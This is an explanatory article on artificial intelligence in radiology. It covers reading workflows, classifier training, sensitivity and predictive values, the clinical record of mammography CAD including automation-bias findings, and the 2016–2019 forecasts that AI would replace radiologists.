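# Artificial intelligence in radiology: the forecasts, the evidence and the oversight of clinical use

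## What radiologists do and how a reading is judged

Radiology is the branch of medicine that uses images of the inside of the body to diagnose disease and sometimes to guide treatment. The images come from X-rays, computed tomography (CT, which builds cross-sections of the body from many X-ray measurements), magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), ultrasound and nuclear medicine. Radiologists are the doctors who interpret them. Here, a reading means the interpretation of a scan by a person or a machine, and it ends in a written report. Software has assisted with this work since the late 1990s, and around 2016 many people came to expect that it would soon do much more. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* (2025), Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford University, recalls that many experts then predicted machine learning would displace much of what radiologists do.

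### From the order to the signed report

Suppose a man comes to an emergency department with sudden chest pain and shortness of breath. The doctor suspects a blood clot in the arteries of the lung and orders a CT scan of the chest. The *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, guidance from the American College of Radiology, the main professional body of US radiologists, recommends that the order give the patient's signs and symptoms, and says a specific question helps. An order that reads "Chest pain, clot?" leads to a different scan from one that reads "cough for six weeks". Even at this stage, software could check whether the test suits the patient's history.

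A radiologist then chooses the scan protocol, which sets the part of the body to cover and whether and when to inject a contrast agent. For a suspected clot, the contrast has to fill the lung arteries at the moment of scanning. A technologist positions the patient and runs the machine, and a computer reconstructs the raw signals into pictures. Langlotz lists protocol selection and reconstruction as tasks where AI could be used, along with summarising the medical record, which the radiologist otherwise has to search by hand.

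The finished images go to the hospital's picture archive. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* describes how the archive generates a worklist for each radiologist based on the department's rules and the radiologist's specialty. Software that detected a probable clot could move this man's scan to the top of the list.

The radiologist then interprets the images, which is the core of the job. This involves going through the slices, comparing them with any earlier scans and deciding what is abnormal and what it means. Averaging two observational studies, Langlotz estimates that radiologists spend about two thirds of their time performing and interpreting imaging exams. Langlotz also describes several kinds of software that could help with interpretation. Detection software points out areas that are probably abnormal, classification software ranks the possible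 diagnoses, and other programs take measurements, such as the diameter of the aorta.

The report follows a fairly standard order. The College suggests starting with the relevant clinical information, the technique, the findings, any limitations of the scan and a comparison with previous examinations. The report then ends with an "impression", which gives a specific diagnosis where possible, a list of candidate diagnoses where appropriate, and any further tests that would settle the diagnosis. Here the radiologist writes that a clot blocks a branch of the right lung artery. The scan also shows a small nodule in the left lung that nobody was looking for, and the report recommends another scan in some months to see whether it has grown. A language model could draft all of this for the radiologist to correct and sign. If the emergency doctor needs an answer at once, the radiologist may issue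 a preliminary report, and should alert the doctor if the final version differs in a way that matters.

The College restricts interpretation more tightly than any other step. Its guidance allows only physicians, including those in training, to do it. This applies even to a draft that only the radiologist will see, because the content of the text and the thinking behind it make it an interpretation. The rule concerns technologists, nurses and other staff, but by the same reasoning a program that drafts findings is also interpreting, even if its maker calls it something else.

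The clot is too urgent for the usual channels. The College considers a telephone call or a conversation in person appropriate for urgent findings, and asks for a record of the date, time, method and name of the person who received the news. The nodule falls under a separate provision for significant and unexpected findings that need no immediate action but may worsen if forgotten. An electronic message is enough for these if the system confirms that someone received it. Software could send such alerts and follow up when no one replies. It could also explain the report to the patient. According to Imaging Technology News' *When Patients Read Radiology Reports First* (2026), patients see nearly half of all reports before the doctor who ordered the scan does.

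Radiologists do not handle some of the surrounding work. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* (El Rai, Far and colleagues, 2026) lists nine stages between the order and the follow-up, including insurance approval, billing and scheduling. It finds that research on AI has concentrated on image analysis and reporting.

### How an image classifier works

Most of the systems that analysed scans in the years after 2016 were classifiers built with deep learning, a method in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional neural networks*, describe the usual design. Developers collect a large number of scans and attach a label to each, for instance "cancer" or "no cancer". To the computer a scan is a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. The network slides small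 grids of adjustable weights, typically three by three, across the image; at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products, so that one grid may respond to vertical edges and another to outlines. Later layers do the same with the output of earlier layers and pick up more complicated patterns. The last layer condenses everything into a score, commonly between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss function measures the gap between score and label, and the training procedure then shifts every weight *w* a little in the direction that shrinks the loss *L*:

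w := w − α × ∂L/∂w

Here α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. After many rounds the scores come to resemble the labels. The developers compare versions of the network on a second set of scans, the validation set, and keep a third, the test set, for a single final check. They need the third set because choosing a version by its validation results fits the choice to those scans.

The network outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the system flags the scan. Two hospitals can run identical software with different thresholds and get different numbers of flags.

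### Measures of accuracy

A reader, human or machine, can miss a disease that is present or report one that is absent. Sensitivity and specificity measure these two errors separately. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the reader flags, calculated as true positives divided by the sum of true positives and false negatives. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the reader clears, calculated as true negatives divided by the sum of true negatives and false positives. *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy*, in the medical reference work StatPearls, gives these standard formulas.

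If 10,000 women attend breast screening and 80 of them have cancer, a reader with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98% finds 60 of the cancers and misses 20. The reader also gives a false alarm to 2% of the 9,920 women without cancer, or about 198 women.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Cleared | 20 | 9,722 | 9,742 |
| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

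These figures are close to real practice. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023) examined 257,671 screening mammograms (X-rays of the breast) from southern Denmark, 0.8% of them from women with cancer, in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third settled disagreements. Together they reached a sensitivity of 73.9% and a specificity of 97.9%.

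Accuracy, the share of all readings that were correct, is nearly useless here. The reader in the example is right about 9,782 women, or 97.8%. Someone who called every scan normal without looking would be right about 9,920, or 99.2%, and would find no cancer at all. *AI-Based Glioma Grading for a Trustworthy Diagnosis*, a paper on classifying brain tumours, makes the general point that when one class is rare, always predicting the common class produces a high and misleading accuracy.

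Patients and their doctors usually have a result and want to know what it means. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, which in the example is 60 out of 258, or 23%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who are free of it, which is 9,722 out of 9,742, or 99.8%. The Danish radiologists had values of 22.0% and 99.8%. More than three in four of the women this reader flags do not have cancer, despite a specificity of 98%, because there are so many healthy women that 2% of them outnumber the women with cancer.

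Predictive values therefore depend on how common the disease is. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the share of chest X-rays with an abnormality at 1% to 20%. With a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 98%, a flag would be correct 27% of the time if 1% of X-rays were abnormal and 90% of the time if 20% were, while the negative predictive value would fall from 99.7% to 94%. Sensitivity and specificity may also change, since hospital patients often have more advanced disease than people at a screening clinic.

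A high negative predictive value is particularly easy to misread. If the reader in the example found 30 of the 80 cancers, half as many as before, the negative predictive value would fall only from 99.8% to 99.5%. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* makes the same point about AI systems, which can have a high negative predictive value but reduced sensitivity for subtle abnormalities.

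Sensitivity and specificity also depend on the threshold for flagging an exam. Raising it lowers sensitivity and increases specificity. Elhakim and colleagues tested two thresholds for Transpara, a commercial system that scores each mammogram from 0 to 10. At 9.57, the system flagged 1,301 of 2,041 cancers, with a specificity of 96.5%. At 9.71, it flagged 1,197, with a specificity of 97.8%. The higher threshold therefore missed 104 more cancers but avoided roughly 3,300 false alarms. Choosing between them requires a judgment about the harm of late diagnoses and needless recalls, which can't be settled with more training data.

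To compare systems without settling on a threshold, researchers use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that the system scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the screening example, pairing each woman who has cancer with each woman who does not gives 80 × 9,920 = 793,600 pairs, and an AUC of 0.9 would mean that the system ranks 714,240 of them correctly. The AUC is convenient, but it averages over thresholds that no screening programme would accept, and two systems with the same AUC can differ considerably at the threshold a hospital uses.

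Calculating any of these numbers also requires a way to determine who had the disease. Elhakim and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if laboratory examination of tissue confirmed it at screening or before the next screening within 24 months, and as healthy if she stayed free of cancer over that period. Without the follow-up, missed cancers would have been counted as correct negatives. Of the 2,041 cancers, 562 were interval cancers, diagnosed between a screening that found nothing and the next one. Some interval cancers are visible on the earlier mammogram in hindsight and others are not, so 100% sensitivity may be impossible for any reader.

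### The ways of using AI

A hospital can use the same classifier in several ways, which differ most in how much the radiologist still does. *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* grades AI's share in a report on six levels, from a report the radiologist produces alone to one that no radiologist validates.

Computer-aided detection leaves the most to the radiologist. The German company Vara, which sells AI for breast screening, defines it as software that points out a region on the image without rating how suspicious it is. The radiologist reads the whole scan and accepts or dismisses each mark.

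Computer-aided diagnosis software characterises a spot, for example by giving a level of suspicion or a type of lesion. The radiologist still decides, but has to adopt or overrule a high suspicion score, whereas a mark only directs attention to the spot.

The simplest triage software reorders the worklist, and a radiologist still reads every scan. A scan flagged for a possible clot moves up, and each scan it overtakes waits longer, including any in which the software missed something. The software's scores can also determine how many radiologists read a scan. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes a Swedish scheme in which two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest of ten possible scores and one radiologist read the rest. US regulation treats triage software as a separate type of device from detection and diagnosis software,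 a distinction that also appears in the American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition*.

AI is used as a second reader mainly in European breast screening, where double reading of every mammogram by two radiologists is common. The AI replaces one of the radiologists, and the results then depend heavily on how disagreements are resolved. Sossavi and colleagues distinguish programmes in which another radiologist arbitrates from designs that recall the woman if either the AI or the radiologist flags her scan. Arbitration adds work but lets a radiologist discard the AI's false alarms, whereas under the second design each false alarm leads to a recall.

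In autonomous reading, the system issues the result and no radiologist looks at the scan. Proposals mostly limit this to normal scans. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* shows how a single score can sort mammograms. The system classes a mammogram as normal if its score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends those in between to the radiologist. This becomes autonomous reading if no radiologist reads the mammograms classed as normal. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* proposes a version for the United Kingdom in which the treating clinician could still ask for a radiologist's review.

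The appeal is that, by Vara's figure, around 97% of screening mammograms are normal. The risk is harder to judge from the usual statistics. If a system cleared 5,000 of the 10,000 women in the example at random, it would miss about 40 of the 80 cancers, and its negative predictive value would still be 99.2%. The risk is better judged by comparing the number of cancers among the cleared scans with the number radiologists would have missed in the same scans.

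## 1998 to 2015: The first software to mark suspicious spots on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) entered American breast screening in June 1998, when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, approved the ImageChecker machine. The Californian company R2 Technology had developed it from research at the University of Chicago. Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998) gave the list price as $179,500. Within fifteen years, most American screening mammograms were analyzed with CAD, although the largest studies of its use in clinics found no benefit.

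### How the software worked

Mammograms were still on film in 1998. A laser scanner converted the film into a digital image, and the program searched the image for two signs of cancer, masses and tiny specks of calcium called microcalcifications.

Programs of this generation generally followed steps that engineers had designed. The software cleaned up the image and outlined regions that stood out from the surrounding tissue. It then measured each region's size, shape, compactness and brightness, and a classifier combined the measurements into a score. If the score passed a threshold, the program marked the region. ImageChecker already used neural networks to tell lesions from normal tissue. The older designs differed from the deep learning systems that came after about 2012 because people chose the measurements. A cancer that looked ordinary on those measurements was likely to go unmarked,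 however many examples the developers collected.

The FDA's approval order, in *Premarket Approval (PMA)* (1998), describes a system that brings regions to the radiologist's attention after the initial reading, to reduce oversights. The radiologist was then supposed to go back to the film and decide whether each marked region deserved a second look.

Most of the software's marks were false. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) cites an evaluation in which ImageChecker marked about 90% of cancers but placed an average of 2.06 marks per case. In a laboratory test reported in *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, the software marked 73 of 89 mammograms from women without cancer.

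According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists find four or five cancers in every 1,000 women screened. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD would raise that by 20%, or about one more cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks.

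### Why the early tests looked good

R2's own research suggested that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker picked up as many as 85% of those. At the time of approval, Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device had raised radiologists' detection rate from about 80% to almost 88%.

R2 Technology's marketing went further, claiming that for every 100,000 cancers found by screening, ImageChecker could lead to early detection of up to 20,500 more. AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001) repeated the claim. A claim for a newer version put the figure at 30,500. In February 2002 the FDA approved a narrower claim, reproduced in beudamed's *P970058 S012*, of earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers among women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

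Such results did not transfer to clinics partly because far fewer women there have cancer. The laboratory test mentioned above used 120 old mammograms that radiologists had originally passed as negative, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. Nineteen radiologists read the set with and without CAD. With it, their sensitivity rose from 32% to 42%, and the share of healthy women they would have recalled for more tests rose from 17% to 24%. That is about two extra false alarms for each extra cancer found, in a set where more than a quarter of the women had cancer. If the same two changes occurred in a clinic where 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, CAD would cause about 140 extra false alarms for each extra cancer found.

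Other early studies took place in real clinics but used a design that was almost certain to favour the software. At a breast centre in Plano, Texas, Freer and Ulissey studied 12,860 women. A radiologist read each mammogram without CAD, then immediately looked again at the areas the software had marked. The second look raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%. According to CancerNetwork, the radiologist and the software both found 32 of the cancers, the radiologist alone found 9, and the software alone found 8. *Screening mammograms* (2006), a Mayo Clinic study that used the same sequence, found 8 cancers in addition to the 105 found before the second look.

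These are real cancers, and the studies are decent evidence that marks can draw attention to something a radiologist has overlooked. However, a cancer found at the first reading counted whether or not the software marked it, so the total could only go up. The studies therefore could not detect harm from radiologists searching less carefully because they expected help, or dismissing a doubtful spot because the software had not marked it. Radiologists who know that a second look is coming may also be less thorough at the first, which would exaggerate the benefit.

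### Payment and spread

Radiologists were slow to adopt CAD at first, using it for less than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. That year Medicare, the federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65, began to pay extra for it, and it increased the payment in 2002. By 2008, according to Lehman's team, CAD accompanied 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives the same share for the whole country in 2010. In the large group of clinics that Lehman's team tracked, 83% of screening mammograms in 2012 were digital images read with CAD.

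Medicare paid clinics roughly $7 extra per examination for using the software, and many private insurers paid more than $20, which added up to over $400 million a year. Clinics received this money whether or not the software helped their radiologists find more cancers, which hardly anyone had measured. The payments and the convenience of digital images, which removed the need to scan film, probably explain the software's spread better than the evidence that it worked.

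### CAD in ordinary clinics

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published the first large study of CAD in community practice in 2007. They analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women, taken between 1998 and 2002 at 43 facilities in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington. Of these women, 2,351 received a diagnosis of breast cancer within a year of screening. Seven of the facilities introduced CAD during the period, all of them with ImageChecker, so the researchers could compare results at those seven before and after the change, and with results at the 36 that never used it.

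After the seven facilities introduced CAD, their radiologists recalled more women, and the biopsy rate rose from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose by 3.6 percentage points, but only 156 women with cancer had had a mammogram read with CAD, so this could easily have been chance. Even if the gain was real, there were 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found, according to *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the study. After adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities, the AUC was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without.

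Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, also rose from 28% of the cancers found before CAD to 37% afterwards. The software was good at marking calcifications, which often accompany this condition. Some of these growths would become dangerous and others never would, so it is unclear how much finding more of them helped.

Defenders of CAD reasonably objected that the earlier study covered the first years of a new product, when radiologists were still getting used to it, and that the mammograms were on film. Lehman and colleagues designed their study to address these objections. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 323,973 women. Between 2003 and 2009, 271 radiologists at 66 facilities had read these mammograms, using CAD for about four fifths of them.

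| | Seven facilities before CAD, 1998–2002 | The same facilities with CAD | Digital mammograms without CAD, 2003–2009 | Digital mammograms with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Women recalled per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

This time CAD did not increase false alarms, but it did not help either. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result. Radiologists may have learned to disregard most of the marks, which would remove both the extra recalls and any benefit. That would fit another experiment that Lehman's team cites, in which CAD neither improved nor worsened radiologists' interpretations of digital mammograms.

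The most worrying result concerned 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. Comparing radiologists with themselves removes differences in skill but not differences between the mammograms, and clinics may have used CAD more often for difficult ones. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to treat this subgroup result with caution. I put much more weight on the overall finding of no benefit, which rests on over 3,000 cancers and agrees with the earlier study on the main point, that clinics using CAD did not find more cancers.

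### Software against a second radiologist

European guidelines call for double reading, according to *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading* (Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2012), so the practical question in Europe was whether CAD could replace the second radiologist. Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, had already described CAD in 1998 as "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

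Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, came to much the same view. The fuller version, *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography*, covers ten studies that compared one reader using CAD with one reader alone, and seventeen that compared two readers with one. A second reader increased the number of cancers found and, with arbitration, lowered the recall rate. CAD increased recalls, and the evidence that it found more cancers was weaker. Recall results varied a lot between studies, and the comparison between CAD and a second reader was indirect, since the two sets of studies took place in different clinics.

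*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women in England, gave CAD its best result. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The recall rates were 3.9% and 3.4%, so using CAD saved one reader's time but led to about five more recalls per 1,000 women. This is stronger evidence than an observational study can offer, and it makes it hard to argue that CAD was useless everywhere. But the trial did not compare CAD with one unaided reader, which would have shown how much the marks contributed. American clinics mostly relied on one reader, so they were paying for that contribution.

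### When the software missed the cancer

By then there was already some evidence of how CAD might do harm. Taylor, Champness and colleagues had reported a British trial in *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on the sensitivity and specificity*, and found no significant difference between readings with and without the software's marks. Alberdi and colleagues wanted to estimate how often readers make the wrong decision when the software has missed a cancer, but the trial contained too few such cancers. They put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. The software had marked only the wrong places on 11 of these and nothing on the other 9.

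Twenty readers from the earlier trial read the set with the software's output. They found 52% of the cancers, far fewer than expected. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers gave the same films to 19 other readers without the output, and these readers found 68%.

| Cancers, by what the software had done | Found by readers with the marks | Found by readers without them |
|---|---|---|
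| Marked in the right place (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all (9) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 | 52% | 68% |

The difference was largest where the software had marked nothing on the film. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on a mammogram, but the difference remained when those six were excluded (61% against 73%).

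The readers may have searched unmarked films less thoroughly. They may also have noticed a doubtful spot and taken the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, which would mean using a detection tool for diagnosis. Either habit would have been reasonable, because each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial had included only one or two unmarked cancers and six to eleven unmarked normal cases, so an unmarked film usually came from a healthy woman. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked films showed cancer, and nobody had told the readers that the software would be so much worse. The same reliance seems to have helped with normal cases. On unmarked films from healthy women, readers were right 94% of the time with the software and 88% without it.

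This experiment was a laboratory test with artificial numbers of cancers and software failures, so it cannot show that doctors defer to software more in clinics than in laboratories, although Mousa cites it as evidence of this. The researchers also did not assign readers to the two groups at random. The experiment does show a mechanism that the sequential studies could not have detected. Experiments on automation bias from 2018 onwards examined this mechanism with newer systems.

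### After the extra payment ended

Medicare stopped paying more for mammograms read with CAD in 2018, twenty years after the FDA's approval. By then deep learning had changed the software, and CAD's failure in the field studies does not show that later systems would fail too. Those studies tested programs that marked most healthy women's mammograms, and much of the harm came from those marks. A system with far fewer false marks would give the radiologist a different task. *Study shows AI can bring specialist-level breast cancer detection to more patients* (Axente, 2026), a company account, reports that general radiologists found 4.99 cancers per 1,000 examinations with a newer system, up from 3.76. Randomised trials have also tested newer systems in European screening.

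Better software does not necessarily stop radiologists from overlooking cancers on films it leaves unmarked. If a program misses fewer cancers, radiologists have better reason to trust it and may be less likely to catch the ones it does miss. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often each happens, which studies of the old products cannot show for the new ones. The old products do offer a lesson about testing, since neither a program's score on selected cases nor a radiologist's score with the program in a laboratory was a good guide to what happened in clinics. Insurers have been slower to pay for the new software. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), insurance did not yet cover AI for mammography in late 2024, and some practices charged the women themselves.

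## 2016 to 2019: The forecasts that AI would replace radiologists

By 2016, deep learning had improved so quickly at recognising objects in photographs that several prominent researchers and doctors expected it to take over much of the reading of scans, despite the disappointing record of computer-aided detection. The best-known forecast came from Geoffrey Hinton, a University of Toronto computer scientist who did much of the early work on neural networks and later won a Nobel Prize for it.

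### Hinton's prediction and his advice

Hinton spoke on 27 October 2016 at the Rotman School of Management, at a conference held by Creative Destruction Lab, a programme for start-up companies. *Is the Singularity Near?*, a page on a retired radiologist's teaching website, gives the fullest wording of his remarks. Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't noticed yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years, because the software would get a lot more experience. He then allowed for a delay, saying "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already." *AI versus MD*, a New Yorker article (Mukherjee, 2017), quotes Hinton giving the same five- and ten-year estimates in an interview.

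Joshua Gans, an economist at the university, was in the room and found the argument compelling. Nobody on the stage disputed it. Writing almost ten years later, Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton predicted that AI would perform the diagnostic task without a human, which he was well placed to judge. But whether to stop training radiologists also depends on what else they do, how many scans doctors order and what the law allows, and Hinton had no special knowledge of these.

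Hinton's prediction that AI would "do better than radiologists" could mean finding disease on an image more accurately or doing the whole job better. In 2025 he said he had meant image analysis alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*.

The advice was risky because training takes years. After medical school in the United States, radiologists spend a year in general medicine, four years in radiology and one or two in further specialisation, according to a radiology resident writing in The New Republic. If training programmes had stopped admitting doctors in 2016 and started again in 2021, the first new radiologists would have arrived in 2026 at the earliest. *Do We Expect More from Radiology AI than from Radiologists?* (2021) treats such forecasts as an ethical matter for this reason. An exaggerated forecast can scare students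 away and leave patients short of doctors, and students who ignore an accurate one may have to retrain.

### The premises of the argument

Hinton gave one reason for his prediction, the software's greater experience, and one for his advice, the existing supply of radiologists. To get from better software to no new radiologists takes at least six premises:

1. Reading a scan is a matter of recognising patterns.
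2. Machines will come to recognise these patterns better than people do.
3. A system that is accurate in tests will be as accurate in hospitals.
4. Reading scans is essentially the whole of a radiologist's job.
5. The amount of work is fixed, so whatever machines do is lost to radiologists.
6. Regulators will allow machines to report scans, and insurers will pay for it.

The prediction could come true even if radiologists had plenty of other work or insurers refused to pay for a machine's reading, but the advice is sound only if every condition on the list is met.

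A common objection was that a neural network, unlike a doctor, cannot explain its answers. Hinton replied that doctors can't really do so either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he draws a "2" and asks what makes it a two. People will offer reasons if pressed, he says, but he can show them other twos with none of the features they name. This is a decent answer, but it leaves open whether the software is right.

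*Are radiologists being replaced by AI?*, an article on the website of the podcast Data Skeptic, was an early response to the premise that a radiologist's job is reading images. It listed radiologists' other duties, such as talking to patients, checking image quality and performing procedures. In their book *Prediction Machines*, Gans and his co-authors expected people to keep five roles, at least in the short and medium term: choosing the image, using live images during procedures, interpreting the machine's output, training machines on new technology, and overruling the machine when they have information it lacks. They thought other specialists might fill these roles instead of radiologists.

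How much this matters can be worked out roughly. Suppose that reading takes up a share *s* of radiologists' time and machines take over all of it. Suppose also that the number of scans grows by a factor *g*, and the rest of the work grows in step. Then:

radiologists needed afterwards = radiologists needed before × g × (1 − s)

Gans estimates that radiologists spend about a third of their time on diagnosis. Langlotz's 2025 average is two thirds, but it also includes performing the examinations. If Gans is right and machines took over diagnosis, the number of scans would have to rise by 50% to keep every radiologist in work, and if machines took over two thirds of the work, it would have to triple.

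When Hinton said there were already plenty of radiologists, he in effect assumed that *g* would stay close to 1. Economists had reasons to doubt this. *Artificial intelligence, machine learning and health systems* applies the work of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo to radiology. Automation has a displacement effect, in which machines take over tasks from workers, and a productivity effect, in which lower costs free up money for tasks that machines cannot do, including new ones. Which effect is larger is an empirical question, and a program's accuracy in reading scans is not enough to answer it.

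### Other forecasts

A month before Hinton spoke, Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency medicine researcher at Harvard, and Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and health policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar forecast in the New England Journal of Medicine. In *Predicting the Future* (2016), they wrote that "machine learning will displace much of the work of radiologists and anatomical pathologists", who examine tissue, and that this would take "years, not decades". Both specialties mostly interpret digital images, which can go straight into an algorithm, and an algorithm performs as well at night as during the day. They expected slower progress with conditions such as sepsis, where doctors lack a clear standard for the right diagnosis, than with tumours, which are either malignant or benign.

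The same article gives good reasons to doubt that the change would come so quickly. It warned that software can fit accidental features of its training data and so look more accurate than it is, and it called for developers to test every model on independent data from other populations or periods. It also said the forecast had already partly come true, because algorithms could replace the second radiologist in breast screening. For this it cited the English trial of 2008, in which one radiologist still read every mammogram, and left out the less favourable American study of 2015. The forecast therefore depended on expectations of newer methods and had little support from clinical evidence.

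Others made similarly strong claims. Langlotz (2019), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?*, considers 2016 the peak of the hype and collects several examples. Andrew Ng, who founded Google's deep learning project, predicted in The Economist that AI would replace radiologists before it replaced their executive assistants. Richard and Daniel Susskind argued in the Harvard Business Review that when professional work is broken into parts, many of the tasks turn out to be routine.

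Radiologists themselves disagreed. *Will computers replace radiologists?* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that Bradley Erickson of the Mayo Clinic forecast that within ten years computers could be reading most routine scans, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, leaving radiologists more time for abnormal findings, procedures and patients. *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (RSNA, 2016) reports that Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told the Radiological Society's annual meeting in November that AI would augment the profession.

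Saurabh Jha, a radiologist, and Eric Topol, a cardiologist, took a position between these in JAMA, another leading medical journal, that same month. They accepted that machines would do much of the reading, but they saw the job as providing information, with the image only a means to it. *Radiologists and Pathologists as 'Information Specialists'* quotes their warning that "radiologists must allow themselves to be displaced by computers" to avoid replacement. Machines would extract the findings, starting with simple tasks such as CT screening for lung cancer, and the doctor would decide which findings matter, whether another test is worth doing and what to tell the clinician.

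Jha and Topol proposed merging radiology and pathology into a single specialty of "information specialists", because both extract information from images. AuntMinnie's *Should radiologists and pathologists unite to master AI?* describes their proposed training, which would have less pattern recognition and more data science and genomics. They suggested that one such specialist could handle screening for an entire African town.

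Jha and Topol were much more cautious than Hinton about the pace of change and the institutional obstacles to it. In Diagnostic Imaging's *Q&A* (2016), Topol repeats another group's estimate that computers could read 260 million images a day for $1,000, but says that human oversight will be important for years and that the change threatens how specialists earn their money. Jha expected regulatory obstacles and thought people could argue about whether the change would take 20 years or 40.

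By 2019 opinion among radiologists had shifted towards Langlotz's prediction that "radiologists who use AI will replace radiologists who don't." *The potential impact of artificial intelligence in radiology*, an editorial from 2017, had already predicted that radiologists who used the technology would have an advantage over those who resisted it. Langlotz's main argument was about rare diseases. Researchers usually compared software with radiologists on one disease or a few, as with CheXNet, a Stanford program from 2017 that looked for pneumonia on chest X-rays. But a catalogue of radiological diagnoses and observations has nearly 20,000 terms. Software could in principle learn the patterns of rare diseases too, but the classifiers of the time needed many labelled scans of each disease. Hinton expected software to outperform radiologists through greater experience, which is hard to gain on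 diseases that few patients have.

Langlotz also compared radiologists with bank tellers. The United States had 60,000 cash machines and 485,000 tellers in 1985, and 352,000 machines and 527,000 tellers in 2002. This shows that automating a central task need not reduce employment, but it is one occupation, and the last actual count Langlotz gives is from 2008. The formula that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't could hold even if most radiologists lost their jobs. If a radiologist with AI could do the work of three without it, two thirds of the jobs could disappear. Langlotz, who disclosed stock options in several AI companies, considered such fears overblown, but that conclusion depends on the growth of demand and does not follow from the formula.

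The forecasts differ a lot in how easily events could refute them.

| Forecast | Deadline | Result that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's prediction: deep learning will do better than radiologists | October 2021, or 2026 with the longer limit | Radiologists still read the ordinary mix of hospital scans more accurately than the best software |
| Hinton's advice: stop training radiologists | At once | A shortage of radiologists, even if software reads scans better |
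| Erickson: computers could read most routine mammograms and chest X-rays | August 2026 | Radiologists still read most of them |
| Obermeyer and Emanuel: machine learning will displace much of radiologists' work | "Years, not decades" | Radiologists still do nearly all the reading in the late 2030s |
| Jha and Topol: doctors will manage information that machines extract | 20 to 40 years, in Jha's estimate | Radiologists still search the images themselves in the 2050s |
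| Langlotz: radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't | None | Radiologists who avoid AI keep their jobs as easily as those who use it, or software replaces both |

Hinton's prediction deserves some credit for being so easy to check. Langlotz's is the safest partly because it has no date.

### The effect on medical students

Worried students soon began asking senior radiologists whether they should join the field. The Applied Radiology editorial *Rest assured, you are safe from artificial intelligence* reports that its author had received dozens of such questions from students, residents and practising radiologists. The resident in The New Republic knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of the forecasts.

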